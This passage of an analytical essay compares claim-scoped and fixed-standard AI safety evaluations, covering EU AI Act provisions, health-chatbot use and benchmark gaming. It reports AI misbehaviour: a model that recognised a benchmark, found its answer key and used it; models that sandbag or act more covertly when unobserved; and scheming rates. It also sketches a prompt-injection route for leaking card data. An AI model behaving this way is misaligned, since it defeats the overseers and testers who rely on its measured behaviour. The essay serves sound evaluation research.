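### Fields without a standard

Carmakers have an international standard, ISO 26262, that sets safety levels for a vehicle's components. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier developers have no equivalent from which to derive requirements. Anyone who writes a fixed test for AI today has to make choices that experts may soon regret, and the test can go out of date within a year, as SecureIQLab's use of the older OWASP ranking shows. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case depends on fitting the argument to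 the system and its context.

The same lack of agreement affects developers' claims. Lee and colleagues found that without a standard classification, one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. Two vendors could therefore both pass a robustness test without showing the same thing. A vendor's list of domains is also no less arbitrary than a laboratory's, and the vendor has a commercial interest in what it includes.

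The best reply is that a bad common list does more damage than one bad claim, because a standard that overlooks a threat can lead every vendor to neglect it, while a vendor that overlooks it exposes only its own customers. This is a serious reason to revise standards often and leave room for further tests, but it does not justify having no common list.

The premise is also weaker than it was a few years ago. The European code already names four risks that every signatory must assess. In July 2026, a ten-member international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance covers how to evaluate and is still well short of an agreed list of what to test.

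### Someone to hold responsible

If a product passes an outside test and then fails in use, its vendor can blame the test, but it has no such excuse if it chose the claim being tested. This is the clearest reason to have developers write the claims, and lawmakers have acted on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that new legislation increasingly treats companies' safety frameworks as a way to hold them to account. California's SB 53 is one such law.

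Testing only what is claimed works only if the claim is definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, partly to establish what each one commits its company to do. Developers also publish "model specs", which describe how they intend their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them. A statement of intent is also harder to enforce than a statement of performance, because a developer can sincerely intend its model to refuse dangerous requests and still release one that answers some of them.

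A more basic problem is that a developer takes on no responsibility for a claim it never made. Large customers can sometimes fix this. A bank can refuse to buy a guardrail until the vendor adds a contractual promise about data leakage, which a tester can then check. A small business that buys the same product online has to accept the documentation as it is.

Even where the premise holds, it is a reason to test every claim, but not to test only the claims. A laboratory can hold a vendor to its promise about injection and also report on leakage.

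### Where to spend the testing budget

The evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe would be expensive. The developer needs experts to write realistic requests, a well-paid red team, and further testing for as long as the assistant is available. No tester could do this in every domain. It seems sensible to focus on the protections users count on, and developers' claims are a rough guide to what those are.

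Some testing costs much less. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a statistical method from exam design to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The method estimates the properties of each question from many test-takers' answers, so a tester can pick the questions that are most informative about a particular model. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97–99%. At that price, a tester can afford to screen a model in domains its developer never mentioned.

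But those savings require a benchmark and answers from many earlier models. Ten questions also aren't enough to measure how long a determined attacker would need to get past a safeguard. The evidence on cost therefore favors quick checks across many domains and expensive testing in a few.

There are better ways to choose those few than by what developers claim. Mukundan and colleagues argue that scrutiny should increase with the severity of the consequences and the difficulty of the evidence. A chatbot's users rely much more on its correct answers than on its refusal to help with a biological weapon, but a failure to refuse could do far more harm. Testers should also consider what is already known, because another test of a well-studied claim may teach buyers less than a first test of something nobody has examined.

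### When the argument holds

Testing only what a developer claims is reasonable under three conditions. First, the product must be narrow enough for its documentation to describe everything it is supposed to do. Otherwise, the developer can excuse almost any failure by saying the product was never meant to do that. Second, the buyer must know enough to notice what the developer left out and to compensate for it. Third, any harm from the omission must fall on the buyer, who could have refused the product or bought another.

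A company with its own security team might buy an injection filter for an internal chatbot that answers questions about the company's published manuals and has no access to personal data. A separate product already checks what employees type into the chatbot. A thorough test of the filter, limited to injection, would give this company nearly everything it needs. If the company later used the same filter for a chatbot that handles medical records, the test would no longer be enough, because a leak would harm patients who had no say in the purchase.

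## What goes untested when the developer sets the scope

Those patients could not have protected themselves by reading the filter's documentation, because nobody would have shown it to them. Their position illustrates a general case against letting developers set the scope, which one can call the coverage argument:

1. The harm a system causes depends on what it can do and how people use it.
2. A developer's claims need not mention either.
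3. A claim-relative evaluation tests only what the claims mention.

It follows that a system can pass a claim-relative evaluation and still cause serious harm.

The third premise is true by definition. The first is incomplete, since harm also depends on safeguards and on who is exposed, but developers' claims may leave these out too. A better objection is that claims influence how people use a system. If a vendor documents its filter as working only in English, a careful buyer will not install it for French customers. But a company with a purchasing department is much more likely to read such a warning than someone with chest pain who consults a chatbot.

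The second premise has exceptions. A law or a large customer can force a developer to address a particular risk, and a developer's claim can be broad enough to cover almost every domain. Still, most developers can choose what to leave out, and one that releases a model without a system card makes hardly any claims to test.

The conclusion is modest. It establishes that a pass does not guarantee safety, but not how often dangerous systems pass. Fixed-standard evaluation is also open to the same argument, because a list of requirements need not mention everything that matters. The choice between them therefore depends on what each tends to miss. Even when a developer is honest and has not narrowed its claims on purpose, they can leave four kinds of gap:

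- capabilities that the developer does not know about;
- uses that it disclaims but can foresee;
- harms to people who never read the claims;
- failures between products that each cover one part of a job.

### Capabilities that the developer does not know about

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the model exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A developer that had relied on the first result to claim that its model posed little cyber risk would have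 been sincerely mistaken.

In that case the testers at least knew to look at cybersecurity. Barnett and Thiergart also expect cases in which nobody thinks to look. A language model trained on genomic data as well as text, for example, might spot biological threats that humans have missed.

Developers' usual methods are poorly suited to finding such surprises. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that its members specify dangerous capabilities in advance and then assess whether a new model has any of them. One quick method is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe. The Forum acknowledges that two models can perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

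A fixed standard would help only partly. It could require every developer to test for cyberattacks, but a standard test with the original scaffolding would also have produced the 5%.

### A chatbot that is "not for medical advice"

Suppose a developer labels a general chatbot "not for medical advice". A laboratory that tested only the developer's claims would skip the chatbot's medical answers, even though the developer can easily foresee that people will ask for them.

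This use is common. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a poll by KFF, a health policy organization, 32% of adults had asked chatbots for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Of those who had used AI for advice on physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

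Some people act on the answers without seeing a provider. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, reported on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Raynes and Maese project that 14 million adults skipped a visit, which looks too high. Only a quarter of adults in their survey had ever used AI for health. That is fewer than 70 million people nationally, and 14% of them is fewer than 10 million.

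None of these figures measures harm. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary, and 22% of users in the same survey said AI had helped them identify health problems earlier. Somebody has to test the answers to find out whether they are dangerous, and a laboratory that evaluates only the uses on the label will not test them.

The developer has a reasonable case too. It warned its users, and a general chatbot can answer questions on almost anything, so no developer could vouch for every use. If a laboratory marked the chatbot down for poor medical answers just as it would for a broken promise, developers would gain nothing by giving honest warnings. But this argument is about blame. The warning affects how a laboratory should describe a bad result, and has little bearing on whether patients need someone to look for one.

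A disclaimer can also be a claim about how the system behaves. If "not for medical advice" means that the chatbot will decline to diagnose people, a laboratory can test that by describing symptoms to it. If the phrase means only that the developer does not want people to use the chatbot for medical advice, no answer from the chatbot could prove the disclaimer false.

OpenAI's health features show how hard it can be to separate the uses a developer claims from those it disclaims. In January 2026, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" but offered to help people understand recent test results. By July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. An evaluation scoped to these claims would cover explanations of test results and leave out diagnosis, but a patient who asks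 what a high reading means may be asking for both.

Testers could also choose the wrong part of the product to test. OpenAI first gave a limited group of users a separate space for health questions, and found that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. A laboratory that tested only the space labeled "health" would have missed most of those conversations.

OpenAI does test medical answers itself, so a disclaimer doesn't mean that nobody has checked them. It works with hundreds of physicians to write realistic scenarios and define a good response, including when the chatbot should send someone to a professional. But the results in its July announcement compare OpenAI's models only with one another. For example, every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on a set of challenging health tasks, and GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, had become better at recognizing when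 someone may need urgent care. These results are evidence of improvement, but the announcement doesn't include how often the models miss an emergency.

### Bystanders, and gaps between products

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain could have read what its developer says it does, but a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image has usually never dealt with the company whose software produced it. That company may have claimed only that its image generator edits photographs quickly and realistically, and a laboratory could confirm both claims without checking whether it can make fake intimate images. Competition won't solve this problem either, because the victims are not customers and cannot switch to another vendor.

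The fourth gap appears when a company assembles its protection from several products. For example, a company that uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails might buy one product to check incoming emails for hostile instructions and another to check the assistant's replies for card numbers. An attacker could hide an instruction in a file that the assistant will later look up, telling the assistant to copy customers' card details to a shared folder. The data would leak even though both products work as documented, because the first never receives the file and the second never inspects the folder.

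A buyer who uses two products for the same job also cannot learn from separate test reports how well they work together. If two injection filters each miss 10% of attacks, the pair will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if both miss the same attacks.

A fixed standard has the same weakness if the laboratory applies it to one product at a time. Someone has to test the assembled system, as SecureIQLab did when it ran F5's firewall and guardrail together.

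### How the EU's AI Act handles unclaimed uses

European legislators dealt with some of these gaps in the AI Act, which has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models.

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or if it is for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. In both cases, classification depends heavily on the system's "intended purpose". Article 3(12), which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote, defines this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider, usually the developer, specifies the purpose in its own instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

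The Act then adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under Article 3(13), this is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out its steps in the version of the Act consolidated in July 2026:

- Article 9(2)(a): identify and analyze known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
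- Article 9(2)(b): estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under the intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- Article 9(2)(c): evaluate other risks that come to light in data gathered after the system goes on the market.
- Article 9(2)(d): adopt measures to address the risks identified under (a).

Under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should also consider risks from the interaction between a system and its environment. This comes close to covering the failures between products.

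These provisions require the provider to look well beyond its own claims, but the rules on testing are narrower. Article 9(6) requires tests to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test against metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. So although a provider must evaluate foreseeable misuse, it might try to do much of this through written analysis instead of tests.

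Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider whose stated purpose keeps its system out of that category does not have to consider misuse under it. The Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, would make it harder to stay out of the category this way. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted the excluded use.

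The chatbot's label would therefore matter little if its advertisements showed it diagnosing patients. But frequent health questions alone would not make the chatbot high-risk, because the use must also fall into one of the Act's two high-risk groups. The guidelines are not binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to follow Article 9. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the compliance date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date for Annex I systems is August 2, 2028.

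### Specified risks for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so it needs a different approach. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, described earlier, offers one way to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up its safety chapter.

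Under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, every signatory must identify the code's four specified risks, defined in Appendix 1.4, whatever it has claimed about its model. It must also search for other risks by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For this list, it must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include public mental health, privacy and non-consensual intimate images, and on reports of serious incidents and near misses. It then analyzes the list and decides which risks are systemic. The possible sources of risk in Appendix 1.3.3 include interactions with other AI systems and use of a model for jobs it is not suited to.

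This covers much of what a developer's claims might omit, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Much weaker models can produce fake intimate images, so a signatory could consider that risk, as the code requires, and then conclude that it is not systemic. It could make the same argument about bad medical advice, which older models also give.

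The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, well before those on high-risk systems. They also bind companies that have not signed the code, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Fixed lists have gaps too

The people who write a fixed standard for evaluations can miss a hazard as easily as a developer can. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, for example, its list of prohibited practices had no specific ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators added one through the Digital Omnibus, along with a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, both bans took effect on December 2, 2026, 28 months after the Act entered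 into force.

The two kinds of omission differ in who can see them and who can put them right:

| | Missing from a developer's claims | Missing from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Anyone who compares the claims with a fuller list | Anyone who reads the list and knows of the hazard |
| Who can correct it | The developer, sometimes under pressure from customers or regulators | The body that maintains the list |
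| How fast | Within days, if the developer is willing | Often months or years |
| Which systems it affects | That developer's | Every system tested against the list |

Speed is one reason to scope evaluations to developers' claims. A vendor that learns of a new attack can test its product and update its documentation within a week, while a standards body may not meet until later.

Omissions are easier to see in a published standard than in a vendor's documentation. When a vendor's documentation doesn't mention leakage, an outsider cannot tell whether the vendor never thought of it, considered it irrelevant, or tested for it and disliked the result. The outsider also needs a fuller list to notice the omission at all. An omission from a published standard is the same for everyone, and a researcher who spots it can raise it with the body responsible for updating the standard.

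That body needs a duty to respond, and the AI Act includes one for Annex III. Article 112(1) requires the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year, and Article 7(1) lets it add uses by delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. But Article 7(3) also lets it remove uses, and the Omnibus postponed the duties on Annex III systems by 16 months. Public control over a list makes it possible to correct omissions but doesn't guarantee that every change will increase protection.

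Some hazards can't be seen by developers or the people who compile hazard lists until a system is in use. Monitoring after release matters more for these hazards than the choice of scope, and both Article 9 and the code require such monitoring.

A fixed list of hazards is most useful against foreseeable misuse and harm to bystanders, because people other than the developer often know about these hazards and can write them down. It is less useful against unknown capabilities, and it is of little use against failures that arise when products interact, unless the laboratory tests those products together.

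### What a test can rule out within its scope

Testing a domain does not settle whether the system is safe there. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability or to the testers' poor prompts, weak tools or too few attempts, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows.

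Even the simplest safety test leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory describes 300 medical emergencies to the chatbot, and the chatbot correctly tells the user to get urgent help every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability is below 5% when *p* exceeds about 1%, so the laboratory can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, *n* tests without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. If users described a million emergencies to the chatbot in a year, a failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 wrong answers.

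The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases are a random sample of what users type, which they rarely are. A physician writing a test case may list the symptoms in order, while a frightened patient may leave out the important one.

For deliberate misuse, testers need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model, but they don't need a strict upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart think this is feasible in principle, particularly against amateurs, if testers have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. They doubt that testers could match a government with large resources. The advantage also disappears if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because attackers can then modify the model just as testers can.

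The code reflects this reasoning. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to try at least as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as the misusers they are worried about would. Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum is more confident about negative results. Its members may look for a "bottleneck" skill that novices would need to build a weapon, such as laboratory technique. If the model cannot supply that skill, the Forum considers this evidence that the risk is sufficiently low. The inference is reasonable when experts have identified a real bottleneck and testers have tried hard to get the model to supply the skill. It fails if novices could build the weapon another way or if better scaffolding would have helped the model succeed.

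Negative results are weakest when the model itself might be the adversary, because it could recognize a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model further on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only for tasks humans already know how to do. There are no examples to train on for a kind of cyberattack that no human has discovered.

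## How developers can game each approach

Under claim-relative evaluation, the easiest way for developers to distort results is to withdraw a claim. Under fixed-standard evaluation, they cannot change the list of domains, but they can tune a product to the tests, or run the tests many times and report the best result. A model that deliberately performs badly can also mislead both its own developer and outside testers.

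### Dropping the weakest domains

If a laboratory tests only documented features, a vendor can raise a product's score by withdrawing claims about its weaker features. The hypothetical Product B scored 85 on input, 70 on output and 40 on retrieval, for an average of 71.25 across 24 scenarios. If the vendor withdrew the retrieval claim, the laboratory would average only the other 21 scenarios, and the score would rise to 75.7. Withdrawing the output claim as well would raise it to 85, without any change to the software.

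To see when this works, write *R* for the average over all claimed domains and *W* for their total weight. If the vendor withdraws a domain with weight *w* and score *s*, the average changes by:

*w* × (*R* − *s*) ÷ (*W* − *w*)

This is positive whenever *s* is below *R*. For retrieval it is 3 × (71.25 − 40) ÷ 21, or about 4.5 points.

Each withdrawal also makes the next one more tempting. Output started only 1.25 points below B's average, but it is 5.7 points below once B withdraws retrieval. A vendor that cared only about this average would keep deleting claims until its best domain was the only one left.

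The same arithmetic can lower a vendor's score when it improves its product. Product A's vendor claims protection only for input, where A scores 90, and A blocks nothing in retrieval. If the vendor adds a retrieval filter that scores 70, customers are safer, but advertising the filter lowers A's average to 84.5.

Dropping domains backfires if the laboratory counts unclaimed domains as zero, because B would then fall to 66.25 and next to 28.3. It has no effect if the laboratory tests every domain anyway. Where neither rule applies, three things restrain vendors:

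- **Buyers who want the feature.** A company whose chatbot searches internal documents may not consider a product that doesn't claim to protect retrieval. This works less well for risks that few buyers know about, such as leaks between users' sessions.
- **Published coverage.** B's coverage falls from 100% to 87.5% and then to 33.3%, so a reader can see that the score of 85 describes a third of the list. The vendor's advertisements may quote only the 85.
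- **Rivals who claim more.** A competitor with a good retrieval filter will happily point out that B lacks one. But if every vendor finds retrieval difficult and drops it, no competitor has a reason to mention it.

A laboratory can fix the list of claims before testing, as SecureIQLab does with its opt-in domains, so that vendors can't change their claims after seeing the official results. But vendors can still run their own tests beforehand and leave out any claims that look weak.

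Withdrawing a claim can also be honest. B stops so few retrieval attacks that customers are better off not relying on it, and a vendor that discovered this should correct its documentation. A laboratory usually cannot tell whether a vendor withdrew a claim for this reason or to raise its average.

Similarly, *GardenBench* (2026) notes that AI developers can report the benchmarks on which a model does well and withhold weaker results.

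### Tuning to known tests

A vendor facing a fixed list of tests can't drop retrieval from it, but it can train its product on the attacks the laboratory is likely to use. It may do this by accident if its training data include a public test set.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts, many of which disguised a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

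The new prompts may have been harder as well as unfamiliar, so it's unclear how much of the drop memorization explains. A small drop also doesn't guarantee a good guardrail. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was one of two models that sometimes answered a request with harmful content instead of classifying the request.

*GuardNet* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A prompt-injection detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorization. But the 200 prompts come from JailbreakBench's collection of harmful and harmless requests, and a harmful request is not necessarily an injection. The detector may have failed partly because the test covered a task it wasn't built for, as with Azure Content Safety in finance.

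General-purpose models can learn test problems from the public web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a well-known set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI used one model to question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem in at least some cases.

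OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the test's public problems to 80.3% in eight months. Much of the rise may be real, since models were improving quickly, but the scores alone don't show how much came from familiarity with the problems.

Familiarity with a test of dangerous capabilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution, but familiarity with a test of protections makes a product look safer than it is.

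Some evidence suggests that tuning models to benchmarks is not widespread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model, found no statistically significant sign that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically. However, this approach could miss tuning that every developer does, because a benchmark on which every model's score was inflated would look like an easy one.

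### Reporting the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, should be hard to tune for because its visitors write their own questions. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site estimates a strength π for each model, assuming that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* ÷ (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*), and converts the strengths into scores like chess ratings.

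*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Reporting only the best of many scores inflates the result because every score includes some luck, and the highest is likely to have been lucky. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Suppose a guardrail blocks 90% of attacks and a laboratory tests it on 300 random ones. The standard deviation of its score is 1.7 percentage points. If the vendor could take the test 27 times, with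 new attacks each time, and report only its best score, it could expect to report about 93.5%.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also measured the value of the data developers collect from Chatbot Arena. The researchers trained three otherwise identical models with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data and compared each with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement was narrow.

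LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that any developer could test privately, that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. It estimated that a developer would gain only about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

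Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena's point about overlapping margins of error is weaker than it looks, because a developer that picks its best score benefits from that random error.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With a median of 163 votes per model, picking the best of 27 versions would add 45 points, giving an expected win rate of 56% against an equal opponent. With 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, it would add only 10 points, giving a win rate of 51%.

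The problem is worse if an AI model replaces the human voters. Messing projects an advantage of 41 points at 3,464 votes with a single AI judge and a single prompt, because extra votes do not remove that judge's quirks. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the advantage to 7 points. Many safety tests also use AI judges. In responses to 36 prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result.

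Developers can also select a different version of a model for each test. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Each published score could then be accurate even if no single version achieved them all.

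### When a model recognizes the test

Both approaches assume that a system behaves much the same in use as in testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) collects evidence that this assumption can fail. In one incident, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably facing a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also examined its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of the real conversations it examined.

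A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, provide stronger evidence that recognition affects behavior. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites further studies that associate models' spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

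Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential (ED) as the difference between how often a behavior occurs in test-like settings, *P*ₜ, and how often it occurs in settings that resemble ordinary use, *P*ᵤ:

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

A guardrail that has learned the typical style of test attacks, and misses attacks written in other styles, also has an Evaluation Differential, because the definition doesn't require a model to detect that it is being tested.

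An overall score cannot show this difference. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves safely half the time in both. If an evaluation weights the two settings equally, both models score 50%, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Repeating the evaluation would only make the 50% estimate more precise. An evaluation that uses only test-like settings is worse because it doesn't measure *P*ᵤ at all.

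Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into four types by what happens to them when a system's behavior differs in this way:

- **ED-stable** claims survive. If a model completed a dangerous task in a test, it remains true that it can do so under those conditions. A claimed limit can also survive if the difference is known to run in the safe direction.
- **ED-degraded** claims become weaker. A test result can no longer show exactly how often something happens in use, though it may still narrow the range.
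- **ED-inverted** claims may be the reverse of the truth. A behavior stays within a safe limit in the test and exceeds it in use.
- **ED-undetermined** claims await more evidence, because nobody can estimate the difference. The tester may lack access, or the task may exist only as a test.

In one example of an inverted claim, a developer claims that its model schemes in at most 10% of cases, and the model schemes in 5% of tests. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 points, meaning that the model schemes 20 points more often in use than in tests, the rate in use is 25%. Any differential below −5 points would make the claim false.

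A claim-relative evaluation would have confirmed this developer's claim, and a fixed standard with a 10% limit would have passed the model. Adding domains doesn't help if the model recognizes the tests in those domains too. A standard test may be easier to recognize because every developer's model faces the same format, but an elaborate scenario written to check one company's claim can look just as artificial.

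Developers can respond by narrowing their claims, a risk that Vishwarupe and colleagues call "restricted-claim shopping". A company might replace "our model rarely deceives users" with "our model rarely deceived users in our tests". This is similar to dropping a domain, but the company drops the conditions of ordinary use instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors print the original and narrowed claims side by side, but readers would still have to notice the difference.

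### Cost, detection and side effects

Dropping a domain takes almost no engineering work, since a vendor only has to edit its documentation, but it may reduce sales. Tuning a product requires test data and training time, and can make it worse at other things. Private attempts are easy for a large developer, which usually has several candidate versions near the end of development, but a small company may have only one.

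Outsiders can detect a dropped domain by comparing the documentation with an older version, but tuning to a benchmark takes more work to find. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) looked for it in speech recognition models by using mistakes in benchmarks' official transcripts. A model that reproduces a mistake that the recording contradicts has probably learned the benchmark. Most of the models tested showed signs of optimization on at least one of four checks.

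Private attempts are the hardest to detect. Singh and colleagues found Meta's by collecting thousands of contests from a public site, but outsiders could not collect such data inside a company. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing. That number depends on how similar the hidden versions are, because near-copies offer fewer chances of a lucky score. On another public leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads between neighboring models were too small to be statistically convincing even if each developer had made only one attempt.

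Gaming a fixed standard can still make a system safer. Attackers reuse known techniques, so a guardrail tuned to a public list of attacks will stop some real ones. Testing several versions privately can also help if the versions differ, because the developer may release a better one. LMArena defends private testing on these grounds. Dropping a domain from the claims doesn't change the product and removes a reason to improve it, although a buyer who reads the new documentation may stop relying on a weak protection.

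Narrowing an evaluation's scope is the worse problem when few people check the documentation. If buyers are informed and the evaluation's coverage is published, private test attempts are more worrying, because even careful readers may be unable to see them.

### Which remedies work against which kind of gaming

| Remedy | Dropped domains | Tuning to tests | Best of many attempts | Test recognition |
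|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test cases | No | Mostly | No | Little |
| Published coverage | Yes, if buyers look | No | No | No |
| Public record of every attempt | Only if it lists withdrawn claims | No | Yes | No |
| New test of the chosen version | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Same tasks in realistic settings | No | Partly | No | Yes, if the settings are convincing |

Secret test cases make it harder to memorize answers, but a vendor that has dropped retrieval from its claims will never face the secret retrieval attacks. Developers can also still tune a model to the general style of the tests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, kept their attacks secret, partly to reduce overfitting. They gave eight models 264 prompts, first plain and then rewritten with known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The average share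 of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

One possible explanation is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. A developer can train a model to do this without seeing the secret prompts, because jailbreak techniques are public. A laboratory could check for this by applying the same techniques to harmless requests, much as SecureIQLab uses false-positive scenarios.

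Keeping a test secret may also do less to keep it useful than people expect. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied saturation, in which the best models all score near the maximum, and its findings challenge the assumption that private test sets protect against it.

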